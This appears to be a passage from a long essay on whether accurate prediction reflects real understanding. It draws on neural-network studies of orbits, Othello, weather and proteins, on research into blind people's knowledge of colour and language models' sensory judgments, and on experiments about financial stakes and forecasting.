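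Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its R², the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. A rule that always predicts a planet's previous position would have an R² of about 0.998, judging by the errors Vafa and colleagues report for it. But the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the rule's, so it had learned a great deal about orbits.

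In Newtonian mechanics, a system's state consists of its bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine how the bodies will move. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the state. After training on them, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

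They then trained it to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. To see what law they implied, the researchers ran five samples of them through a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. It returned five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance and varies by less than a factor of two whatever the mass. With a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law all five times.

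These formulas are good evidence that the network was not using Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it was using five other laws. The program returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule. In that case, small differences between samples can change which formula fits best.

The same paper tested Othello networks by giving each position a random label of 0 or 1. A score of 1 means that a network always gives the same answer for the same position, and 0 means that its answers are uninformative. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708, so learning to predict legal moves 99.9% of the time had not improved this score. The trained network was also worse at telling different positions apart, scoring 0.624 compared with the untrained network's 0.843. It was especially likely to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves, which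 makes sense because it had only been trained to predict legal moves.

This doesn't overturn the earlier Othello experiments. The edits by Li and Nanda showed that a network uses the board to choose moves, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether it uses the board when learning an unrelated task from only 100 examples. A driver may likewise use a mental map to get home but not to guess house prices. Training on Othello did help the study's four other types of network treat identical positions alike. It also helped the transformer answer more natural questions about the board. For example, it raised accuracy on which colour had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%, which is hard to explain if the network had learned nothing about the board beyond its legal moves.

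### Kepler and Newton in the same kind of network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had built it. Instead of giving the network positions as numbers, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, bin 3,500 was no more like bin 3,501 than like bin 12, so the network had to learn from the data which places are near each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear fit from its internal representation to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Because the network couldn't measure distances accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

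More data would help, but slowly. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the network's map, measured as 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the data therefore divides the error by about 2.2, but doubling the number of bins multiplies it by about 2.5. They avoided the problem by giving the network coordinates, so that nearby places had similar inputs from the start.

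This caused another difficulty. When a network predicts a whole orbit, it uses each prediction to make the next, so small errors build up. In early attempts, the predicted planet often crashed into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding small random errors (noise) to the earlier positions during training, so that the network had to cope with imperfect information. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than the best version that used bins.

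A network given the last 100 positions still did not represent forces precisely. It had learned something closer to Kepler's account, in which each planet follows an ellipse. A linear probe could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network seems to have fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and predicted that the planet would continue along it.

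Liu and colleagues then let the network see only the last two positions, and the result reversed. The probe now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, but they are enough for Newton's method. If a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

next position = 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a × Δt².

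Suppose a planet moving straight away from the sun has just gone from a distance of 1.00 to 1.10. Without gravity, it would next be at 1.20. In Liu and colleagues' units, the acceleration towards the sun is 1/r² and Δt is 0.2, so gravity reduces this distance by about 0.2²/1.10², or 0.033, and the planet reaches about 1.17. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate this pull to make a good prediction.

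The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent gravitational forces that nobody built into it. But Liu and colleagues gave it an easier problem than Vafa and colleagues had. All their suns had the same mass, so the network could get the force from distance alone, whereas the suns' masses in the earlier study varied by a factor of ten. They also found the forces with linear probes, but did not run the inductive bias probe or edit the forces to see whether the predicted orbit changed accordingly. And they chose two positions because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs no more. Beisbart's phrase "explanation in, explanation out" therefore applies here too, though less strongly than to the network of Lemos and colleagues, which had some of Newton's laws built in.

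The network with the ellipse predicted better than the network with the forces, which is the most useful result for judging accuracy as evidence. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out their errors, while a force calculated from two positions does not. Ranking the networks by accuracy would have put the one with the less precise representation of forces first. High accuracy showed that each network had found some real regularity, since planets do follow ellipses, but not which regularity it had found.

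An intervention would distinguish them better. If a comet struck a planet and changed its course, most of the 100 earlier positions would belong to the old ellipse. The network with only two positions could predict as before once it had seen two positions on the new course. This experiment would directly test Liu and colleagues' speculation that a grasp of mechanisms is what allows a system to handle radically unfamiliar cases.

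### Weather, proteins and human choices

Weather networks now rival conventional simulations on ordinary forecasts, but the storms that matter most are rare. In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of a network called FourCastNet on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They removed every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from one version's training data. Its global weather forecasts were about as good as before, but it could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, the strongest kind. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network had some success forecasting category 5 storms there. It had apparently learned something about strong cyclones that holds in more than one ocean, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

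Other researchers have tested whether such networks respond to changes as the atmosphere would. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam gave the network Pangu-Weather artificial situations unlike its training data. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. A patch of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it was strong enough, but not if they removed all moisture from the air. In the real atmosphere, however, tiny disturbances grow extremely fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this growth. The network therefore seems to have learned much about how large weather systems behave but little about the small-scale processes that underlie them.

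The evidence for shortcuts is stronger for networks that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested four of them, including AlphaFold 3, on a protein that binds the small molecule ATP. They replaced all the amino acids lining the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place. The networks still put the ATP in the pocket. Even when the researchers used a bulky amino acid that should fill the pocket, the networks still tended to put the ATP there, sometimes with atoms overlapping. The researchers based the expected answers on chemistry, not on measurements of the altered proteins, but two atoms can't occupy the same space. The networks appear to have relied partly on memorized examples of similar proteins.

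Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Its developers further trained an existing language model on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Serre and Pavlick write in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) that Centaur outperforms classical models of cognition on new participants and handles unseen variations of tasks.

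Centaur's critics found that it can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Serre and Pavlick cite a study in which Centaur sometimes predicted choices well without information about the task, by relying on patterns in earlier choices. If a participant repeats her last choice 80% of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, whatever the task. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur on memory for strings of digits and found that it could recall as many as 256, while people usually manage about seven. A model of human memory should reproduce this limit, which Centaur evidently had not learned.

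### Grades of accuracy and further tests

All these networks did well on data similar to their training data, so their accuracy on it did not show which ones had a usable map or board. A better test uses a case where the real structure and a likely shortcut give different answers. The taxi experiments show that when a network fails such a test, researchers also need to examine its internal representation, because it can have the right map but lose track of its position. Editing that representation can reveal this, but only if someone knows the structure well enough to say how the predictions should change, which is easy for Othello and very hard for human choices.

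| Network | Most demanding success so far | A test that would tell more |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Correct moves for edited boards, including impossible ones | Change one rule and count how many games the network needs to adjust |
| Taxi, shortest routes | Similar data only | Train it on as many routes as the wandering network had |
| Taxi, random wanderings | Most routes with forced detours | Edit one street out of its internal map and see whether it goes round |
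| Orbits, coordinates in bins | New solar systems from the same source | Knock a planet off course halfway through its orbit |
| Orbits, two positions | New orbits around suns of one mass | Edit the represented force and see whether the predicted path bends to match |
| Weather networks | Realistic responses to some interventions, and some skill with strong storms in a new ocean | Compare their responses to many small changes with those of a physical simulation |
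| Protein and small-molecule networks | Similar data | Change one amino acid at a time and measure the real binding in a laboratory |
| Centaur | New participants and some changed tasks | Reverse the instructions so that people's choices should reverse too |

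## Can those who lack the experience know the domain as well?

A network can learn the layout of an Othello board from lists of moves alone. Colour looks like a harder case. Max Weber thought that a historian could understand Caesar without having been Caesar, but the historian has at least made decisions of her own, whereas someone blind from birth has never seen any colour.

### Mary and the colour of the sky

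In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She studies vision through a black-and-white television monitor until she has "all the physical information there is to obtain" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*). Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see them. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

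Jackson gave Mary perfect knowledge of what other people do. The Information Philosopher's *Frank Jackson* quotes a passage in which she has found out which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the eye, and exactly how this leads someone to say "The sky is blue". She could therefore predict whatever anyone will say about colour, and leaving the room can't make those predictions more accurate. The story is therefore about whether a perfect predictor might still be missing something, and doesn't show that a predictor needs experience.

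Jackson also held at the time that the felt qualities of experience, or qualia, have no physical effects. But then if Mary looks at a tomato and exclaims that she never knew red was like that, the feel of red can't have made her say so. Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s and now rejects the argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*.

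Many of Jackson's opponents agree that Mary gains something but deny that it is a fact. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that she gains the ability to recognise red by looking, remember it and imagine it. Someone may know all the physics of bicycles and still be unable to ride one. Michael Tye objected that someone looking at an exact shade of red knows what that shade is like, even if an hour later she can't recall it or pick it out from similar shades on a paint chart. If so, knowing what a colour is like isn't quite the same as having these abilities.

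Daniel Dennett rejected Jackson's premise. In his version, someone tries to trick Mary with a bright blue banana, and she notices the trick immediately. She knows how blue and yellow light affect a brain like hers, so she can tell which reaction she is having. If this sounds incredible, that may be because nobody can really imagine knowing all the physical facts. Real people who lack an experience know far less than Mary, and how accurate they can become is an empirical question.

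### What people born blind know about appearance

John Locke supposed that a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow and still think "yellow" referred to their texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested what people born blind know about how common animals look. They gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards with animals' names in Braille or print. The participants ordered the animals by size and height, and sorted them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

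On average, blind and sighted participants ranked the animals by size and height in nearly the same order, though individual blind participants departed from the average order much more. For the sorting tasks, the researchers recorded how often each group put any two animals in the same pile. The correlation between the groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants put white animals (polar bears, sheep and swans) in one pile and pink ones (pigs and flamingos) in another, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups.

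The blind participants' mistakes suggest how they reached their answers. Half of them said hippos have fur, while almost all the sighted participants said skin. Most land mammals do have fur, so this is a sensible guess about an animal one has never touched. The same kind of reasoning led 55% of the blind participants to say that sharks have scales, whereas 75% of the sighted said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so here appearances misled the sighted participants. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

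Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer an animal's looks from the kind of animal it is, rather than remembering descriptions. They argued that if descriptions were the main source, blind and sighted people should agree best on colour, which sighted people find easiest to put into words. But people may seldom mention what is easy to describe. Replying in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) denied that sighted people's language helps with the typical colours of animals. Speakers have little reason to say that a sheep is white, and more reason to mention a black one. The answers about hippos and sharks are therefore better evidence of inference than the poor agreement on colour.

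The same laboratory then studied colour itself. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all the sighted participants. But both groups expected two bananas to be the same colour. They also expected two stop signs to match, because the colour of a stop sign serves a purpose, and thought two books were less likely to match.

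*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) also describes a test with objects that nobody had ever seen. Participants imagined discovering an unknown civilisation on a remote island, with objects such as green gems that supply power and yellow devices that spray odourless chemicals. They then judged how likely another object of the same kind was to be the same colour. Sighted participants had no memories of these objects to draw on, and their answers were similar to those of blind participants. The two groups also gave similar explanations of why real objects have their colours. For example, about half of each group attributed the colours of things like stop signs to convention.

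The blind participants were unreliable on isolated facts about colour but good at the general principles, which is almost the reverse of what Locke's followers would expect. Marina Bedny, the senior author, described to the National Eye Institute (2021) a common belief that blind people can learn such facts but without gaining any deeper understanding of colour. By Woodward's "what if" test, her participants understand a good deal about why things have the colours they do.

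People may also know an object's colour without using that knowledge. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind people took less account of colour than sighted people when judging how similar two objects were, even if they could name the objects' colours correctly. A single-layer Othello network likewise had a record of the board that it didn't use to choose moves. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

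Blind people do lack one ability that Lewis thought Mary would gain, recognising colours by sight. *Consensus Paper* (2023) gives the example of someone blind from birth who wants to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, but they can't use this knowledge until somebody tells them what colour the shirt is. A device that named colours aloud would solve most of this problem without giving them Mary's new experience.

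Blind people don't always know less than sighted people when the two groups disagree. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the groups agree less about how similar various birds are than they do about places. But experts on nature and people who live close to it also tend to judge animals more by behaviour and habitat than by looks, so an ornithologist might well agree with the blind participants.

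### Colours, sounds and movements in language models

Blind people can learn by touching a banana or hearing a bird, while a language model trained only on text has just the words. In 2025 Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, compared blind adults, sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4. They asked all three how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours would help only one object in each pair serve its purpose.

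Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. On average, a sighted participant's answers correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate group of sighted people, and a blind participant's at 0.59. Both groups of participants agreed less with GPT-4, with an average correlation of about 0.5. A blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant mentioned the books at home. GPT-4's explanation referred to instruction manuals "I've seen", although the model had no visual experience.

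Hauptman and colleagues also compared how much more colourful each group judged one member of a pair to be than the other. GPT-4's differences correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not significantly with those of sighted people (0.23). The researchers infer that people and models learn about colour from language in different ways. With only 30 pairs, however, a true correlation of about 0.5 could produce a measured one of 0.23, so the gap between the two correlations may be smaller than it looks.

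Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested models on more of the senses. They compare the problem to using an extinct alien species' library to work out how the species perceived things. They showed a model three pairs of stimuli with people's ratings of how similar each pair was, then asked it to rate other pairs. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for musical pitch, 0.89 for colour and 0.57 for consonants. The best models reached 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments.

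Some of the lower figures reflect inconsistent human ratings rather than poor predictions by the models. When the researchers split their human raters in half, the two halves' ratings correlated at 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4 therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as could be expected from such variable data. The researchers collected both datasets themselves, so the models can't have seen the answers in training.

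The high figure for colour needs more caution because the models received colours as codes such as #FF0000, which states how much red, green and blue light to mix. A system could estimate how similar two colours are partly by comparing the numbers. But this wouldn't explain how GPT-4 used Russian colour words. Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue, and when prompted in Russian, GPT-4 used them for different colours, much as Russian speakers do. The codes were the same in both languages, so the model must have learned the difference from how people use the words. It still overused some names, choosing turquoise for 46 of 330 colours, while people chose it for 15.

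Models have more difficulty with movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of four models. Some ratings were of how exciting a word was or how easily it called up a mental picture. Others were of how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, such as smelling a flower, or by moving a part of the body, such as the torso.

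The researchers tested whether a model resembled individual people less than those people resembled one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory questions, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 did best, passing this test on all seven non-sensory questions, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement. One explanation for the weaker results on the senses and movement is that the models need bodies. Another is that people rarely write down things as obvious as what their torso does when they pick a flower.

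If experience is what the models lack, training on images should help with vision in particular. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images agreed with people better on questions related to vision. Marjieh and colleagues found no advantage specific to vision. GPT-4, whose training included images, beat the average of the older models by 0.15 on colour, but it improved by about as much on pitch, taste and consonants, where images should help little. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI designed to handle sound as well as images.

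These models differ in size and training text as well as in whether they were trained on images, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of images. Researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without. Extra experience may not be the only way to improve a model's ratings. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites a study in which further training on a sample of people's ratings substantially improved a model's other ratings. Either the model learned something about bodies from the sample, or it already had the information and only learned how people use the scale.

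### Passing as a specialist

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans hold that a person can master the language of a specialism without learning to do the work. They call this interactional expertise, and contrast it with the contributory expertise of those who can build the instrument or perform the operation. In their view, acquiring it takes long conversation with specialists, such as a good project manager has, and reading alone isn't enough. The Catholic who advises his Jewish friend on the dietary laws might have this expertise if he had spent years among rabbis.

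Collins, Evans and colleagues tested the idea with an imitation game, a relative of Turing's test. A judge types questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell them apart. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, so they should pass as having normal colour vision. Most people with normal vision have spent little time with the colour-blind, so they should do worse at passing as colour-blind. The results, reported in 2006, matched both predictions. Judges did no better than guessing against colour-blind pretenders, but were much better at catching people with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind, which shows that the game can expose a pretender.

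Collins had by then followed gravitational-wave physics for more than thirty years without practising it. He and a physicist from the field answered the same seven technical questions, and nine specialists compared their answers to identify the outsider. Seven couldn't decide, and two took Collins for the physicist. The stronger evidence is that seven specialists found nothing in his answers to give him away. The two wrong choices are weaker evidence, because two people guessing at random would both be wrong one time in four.

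The game tests only what people can say. A colour-blind man who wins it would still fail to read a number hidden in red and green dots, and the game doesn't show that Collins could repair a laboratory's detector. Colour-blind people do see some colours, so their success doesn't show what someone with no experience of colour could do.

A language model seems an obvious candidate for interactional expertise, since it learns from what specialists say and does none of their work. Collins thinks an individual needs only a minimal body to learn a language. He cites Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth and had never used her hands. She had learned about the world largely from people reading to her, and she talked about it eloquently. Collins thinks a community needs bodies to develop a language about chairs or tennis, but one member can learn that language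 from the others. Dreyfus, by contrast, thought each learner needed a humanlike body.

In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins nevertheless argued that no computer would become fluent in a human language until it was fully part of human society. He thinks written records leave out too much of what specialists know. In 1996, for example, the physicist Joseph Weber co-authored a paper claiming that signals in his detectors coincided with bursts of gamma rays. It looked like any other paper in a physics journal, and an outsider who knew only the journals could not have known that specialists ignored it. Collins has since described this episode in his books, so a model trained on them could learn about it. His argument is more persuasive about opinions that specialists still share only in conversation.

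Collins's claim has done badly as a forecast about ordinary fluency. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked judges to chat by text with a person and a language model for five minutes and say which was human. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Collins had called for a much harder test, though, and five minutes of chat can't establish expertise in gravitational waves. A better test would repeat the physics game with a current model and include questions about recent work that specialists have discussed but not yet written about.

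### Tests of emotional intelligence

If knowing about emotions depends on feeling them, they should be an even harder subject than colour for a system that has never had any. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. ChatGPT then wrote new questions, which human participants found about as difficult as the old ones.

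Questions of this kind describe a situation and ask what someone is most likely to feel, or what would be the best thing to do. For example, a question might describe a colleague taking credit for a woman's work and offer answers such as anger, shame and relief. Test designers usually choose the right answers based on psychological theory or expert judgment. The 44% of answers that ordinary people get wrong may partly reflect disagreement with psychologists, whose books the models were trained on. Some of the published questions may also have been in the models' training data, and the new versions don't rule this out, because only people took them.

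The tests therefore measure knowledge of what people typically feel and what experts recommend. They don't measure whether someone controls her temper, is moved by another person's distress, or notices during a conversation that a friend has gone quiet. A swindler could score well and use this knowledge to choose his victims, much as a psychopathic prisoner may know which acts other people condemn.

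Even so, the scores are evidence against the idea that someone must be able to feel an emotion to know when other people will feel it. Cardinale and Marsh's finding that people with more psychopathic traits were worse at recognising which threats would frighten them seems to conflict with this, but they asked those people about their own reactions. People may also estimate what others feel partly from what they would feel themselves, so that a gap in their own emotions misleads them. A language model relies on what many people have written about fear, and has no fear or fearlessness of its own to generalise from.

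### Reports of feeling and the gaming problem

If a system can suffer, it has what philosophers call moral status, meaning that people have a reason to care for its own sake how they treat it. People usually find out what another person feels by asking. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who work on animal minds, argued in the magazine Aeon in 2023 that asking fails with language models because of what they call the gaming problem.

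Researchers studying animals look for behaviour that feeling would explain. A hermit crab that receives an electric shock inside its shell may abandon the shell, but it gives up a good shell less readily than a poor one, so it seems to weigh the shock against the shell's quality. Nobody has trained the crab on descriptions of pain, so its behaviour is some evidence that the shock feels bad. A language model has learned from an enormous number of sentences in which people describe their pain, fear and joy, and it will produce similar sentences whether or not it feels anything. It can therefore "game" a test based on such sentences, which means that it passes for a reason unrelated to feeling and doesn't imply that it intends to deceive.

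Suppose that, when asked a certain question, 98% of models that felt sad would say so, and 96% of models that felt nothing would say the same. Hearing the statement then multiplies the odds that a model is sad by only 98/96, or about 1.02. Developers can also train models to deny having feelings, which makes a denial equally uninformative. GPT-4 gave a harmless example of the problem when it mentioned manuals it had "seen", since it had learned to write that way from people.

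Andrews and Birch's argument removes one kind of evidence about whether language models feel anything, but leaves the question open. To get round the problem, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner propose keeping a system away from everything people have said about consciousness and seeing whether it raises the subject by itself. If it did, imitation would be a poor explanation. But a language model needs a huge amount of ordinary text, which is full of people who are tired, hurt or afraid. A developer who removed all of that might not have enough left to teach the model to talk.

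Researchers can also check whether a model's reports depend on what is happening inside it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to a model, then asked whether it detected anything unusual. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time. Copying how people write can't by itself explain those answers, because the model had to detect which concept he had added. But a system could detect the concept of pain in its activations without anything feeling good or bad to it.

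## Does having a stake make predictions better or worse?

The studies of blind people and language models were about experience rather than stakes, so they do not show whether a stake improves predictions. A stake might help by making people work harder or focus on what matters. It might also make predictions worse if people come to expect what they hope for. The kind of stake matters because loving a football team gives a person a reason to want one outcome more than another, while being paid for a correct forecast does not.

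### Paying people to be accurate

Economists tend to assume that people think better when better thinking earns them money, while psychologists tend to assume that volunteers are already trying. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much participants could earn by performing well. The most common result was no effect on average performance. Introducing a small payment made a difference more often than raising a small payment to a large one. Camerer and Hogarth did not select the experiments systematically, and they warn that some may have been too small to detect an effect.

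Paying people for correct predictions helps when all they lack is effort. In one kind of experiment, people repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on at random 60% of the time, always guessing red is right 60% of the time. But people tend to guess red about as often as it appears, which makes them right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. In a 1964 experiment of this kind, unpaid participants chose the more frequent light 70% of the time, and the best-paid group chose it 93% of the time. Camerer and Hogarth suspect that unpaid people vary their guesses because the task is boring. If so, pay made participants more willing to put up with the boredom without improving their understanding of the lights.

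Trying harder does not always improve performance. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues measured effort by pupil width, since pupils widen when people concentrate. When participants had to remember which noun went with which number, a larger reward widened their pupils and raised their score from 18% to 55%. In a mental arithmetic task, a larger reward also widened their pupils but did not reduce their mistakes.

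Money also changes what people attend to. Salthouse, Rogan and Prill gave people two sequences of digits or letters to remember at once and split a small payment between the sequences. People recalled about 20% of a sequence that earned them nothing and 80% of one that earned the whole payment. But this kind of focus can make people miss a solution. In 1962 Sam Glucksberg asked people to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. Pay cut the average time from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes when a visual clue pointed to the answer, but raised it from 7.4 to 11.1 minutes when there was no clue.

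In experiments on predicting something from several pieces of information, pay made predictions worse more often than better, though there were only a handful of these experiments. In one, students used other students' grades to guess who had won honours. The researchers gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Students with money at stake were more likely to abandon the formula, and their accuracy was a few percentage points lower than that of the unpaid students.

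In Robert Ashton's 1990 study of bond ratings, the effect of a prize depended on what information people had. Those who had only three financial figures for each company rated an average of 4.64 bonds correctly without pay and 5.58 when competing for a prize of about $120. Those who also had a score summarising the figures did slightly worse with the prize, averaging 6.04 compared with 6.38 without it. The score alone therefore helped more than the prize alone. Camerer and Hogarth similarly compare pay with practice, and a few of the experiments they review suggest that one session of experience improves performance about as much as tripling the pay.

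These laboratory experiments were all short, so they may understate the long-term effect of rewards. Someone whose salary depends on her forecasts for years can take a course, find better data or hire a statistician.

### Real money and play money

Prediction markets reward accuracy outside the laboratory. In a typical market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays 100 if a certain team wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 65 implies a 65% chance of a win. Many economists have thought these markets work because traders risk their own money.

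Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested whether betting real money improves predictions, using 208 American football games from the autumn of 2003. They compared prices at TradeSports, where people bet an average of $7,530 on each contract, with prices at NewsFutures, which used play money. On average, TradeSports gave the losing team a probability of 0.439 and NewsFutures 0.436. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.5. The comparison is quite precise because the two sites' prices for a game differed by only 3.4 points on average. If real money improved the score on these games at all, it probably did so by no more than about 0.004.

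This is weaker evidence against stakes than it may seem. The richest NewsFutures players could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, and others may have played for bragging rights. Players could also read newspapers and look up betting odds, so some of their accuracy may have come from people who did risk money. Servan-Schreiber, who ran NewsFutures, and his colleagues acknowledge that public interest in football and the large betting markets already gave people reasons to look for information. But play money also has an advantage, because only people who have predicted well can become rich in it, whereas a bad forecaster with a large inheritance can move the price in a real-money market.

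Outside sport, real money does seem to help. A later comparison found real-money markets significantly more accurate on events such as whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day, but again found no difference on team sports. One plausible explanation is that fans study football for pleasure, while fewer people will research the day's share prices for nothing. Money would then improve forecasts mainly by encouraging research that people wouldn't do for fun.

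### Reading other people's thoughts

Psychologists measure empathic accuracy by filming someone, asking her to write down what she was thinking and feeling at certain moments, and then having other people guess those thoughts and feelings from the film. Klein and Hodges, in *Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy*, found that women guessed more accurately than men, but only if the researchers had first asked participants about their sympathy for the person in the film. In another experiment, participants could earn $2 for each exact answer and $1 for a partly correct one. Both men and women became more accurate, and the difference between the sexes disappeared.

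Ridinger and McBride (2015), in *Money Affects Theory of Mind Differently by Gender*, point out that Klein and Hodges also told the participants who could earn money that it was important to the researchers that they try their best. This request may have had some of the effect that Klein and Hodges attributed to the money. In Ridinger and McBride's own experiment, 238 students looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose one of four words for the emotion in each. Paying 40 cents per correct answer raised men's scores and lowered women's. A $40 prize for the best of each group of four had larger effects in the same directions, while paying the money to charity made no significant difference. Ridinger and McBride had predicted this pattern because earlier work suggested that payment can displace women's existing motivation to understand others. But only 23 men took the test without any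 reward and 18 with the individual payment. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the result needs repeating.

The best evidence comes from *Motivation and interpersonal sensitivity* (Hall, Blanch and colleagues, 2009), which reports 11 experiments with 1,369 students. In five of them, students could win between $15 and $100 for doing well on tests such as judging a woman's feelings from two-second clips of her face, body or voice. The chance to win money changed their scores by an average of 0.00 standard deviations. In other experiments, students had to recall what a man or woman had said in an interview. Warning them about the test in advance, or urging them to remember as much as possible, improved their recall by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about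 63% of the others.

Hall and colleagues suggest that people know how to try harder to follow words but read faces and voices largely without knowing how. This would also explain the payment effect in Klein and Hodges's experiment, since guesses about filmed thoughts depend mostly on what the person says. In one of Hall's experiments, money did not help, but students who scored higher on a written test of knowledge about non-verbal signals read people better. So effort seems to help people use what they already understand, but it can't replace knowledge they lack.

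Even a large stake in another person's feelings does not guarantee accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*, spouses in long marriages tend to become less accurate about each other's thoughts. Perhaps they stop paying attention because they think they already know what the other is thinking.

### Wanting one side to win

Football fans follow their own team closely, but wanting it to win can bias their predictions. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, collected forecasts from fans in every week of the 2008 American football season. The fans had incentives to be accurate and saw the results each week, but they overrated their favourite teams all season, and by as much after four months as after four weeks. The researchers compared fans with different loyalties across many pairings of teams and showed that the fans' wish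 to win contributed to the bias.

Fans might know better and just refuse to say that their team will lose. An example shows how money can make this expensive. One forecasting contest awards 100 − 400 × p² points, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the losing side. Suppose a fan's team has a 60% chance of winning. If she says 60%, she can expect

0.6 × (100 − 400 × 0.4²) + 0.4 × (100 − 400 × 0.6²) = 4 points.

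A fan who optimistically gives her team an 80% chance can expect to lose 12 points. If she knows the odds, she therefore does best by reporting them, and the more each point is worth to her, the more she loses by being optimistic.

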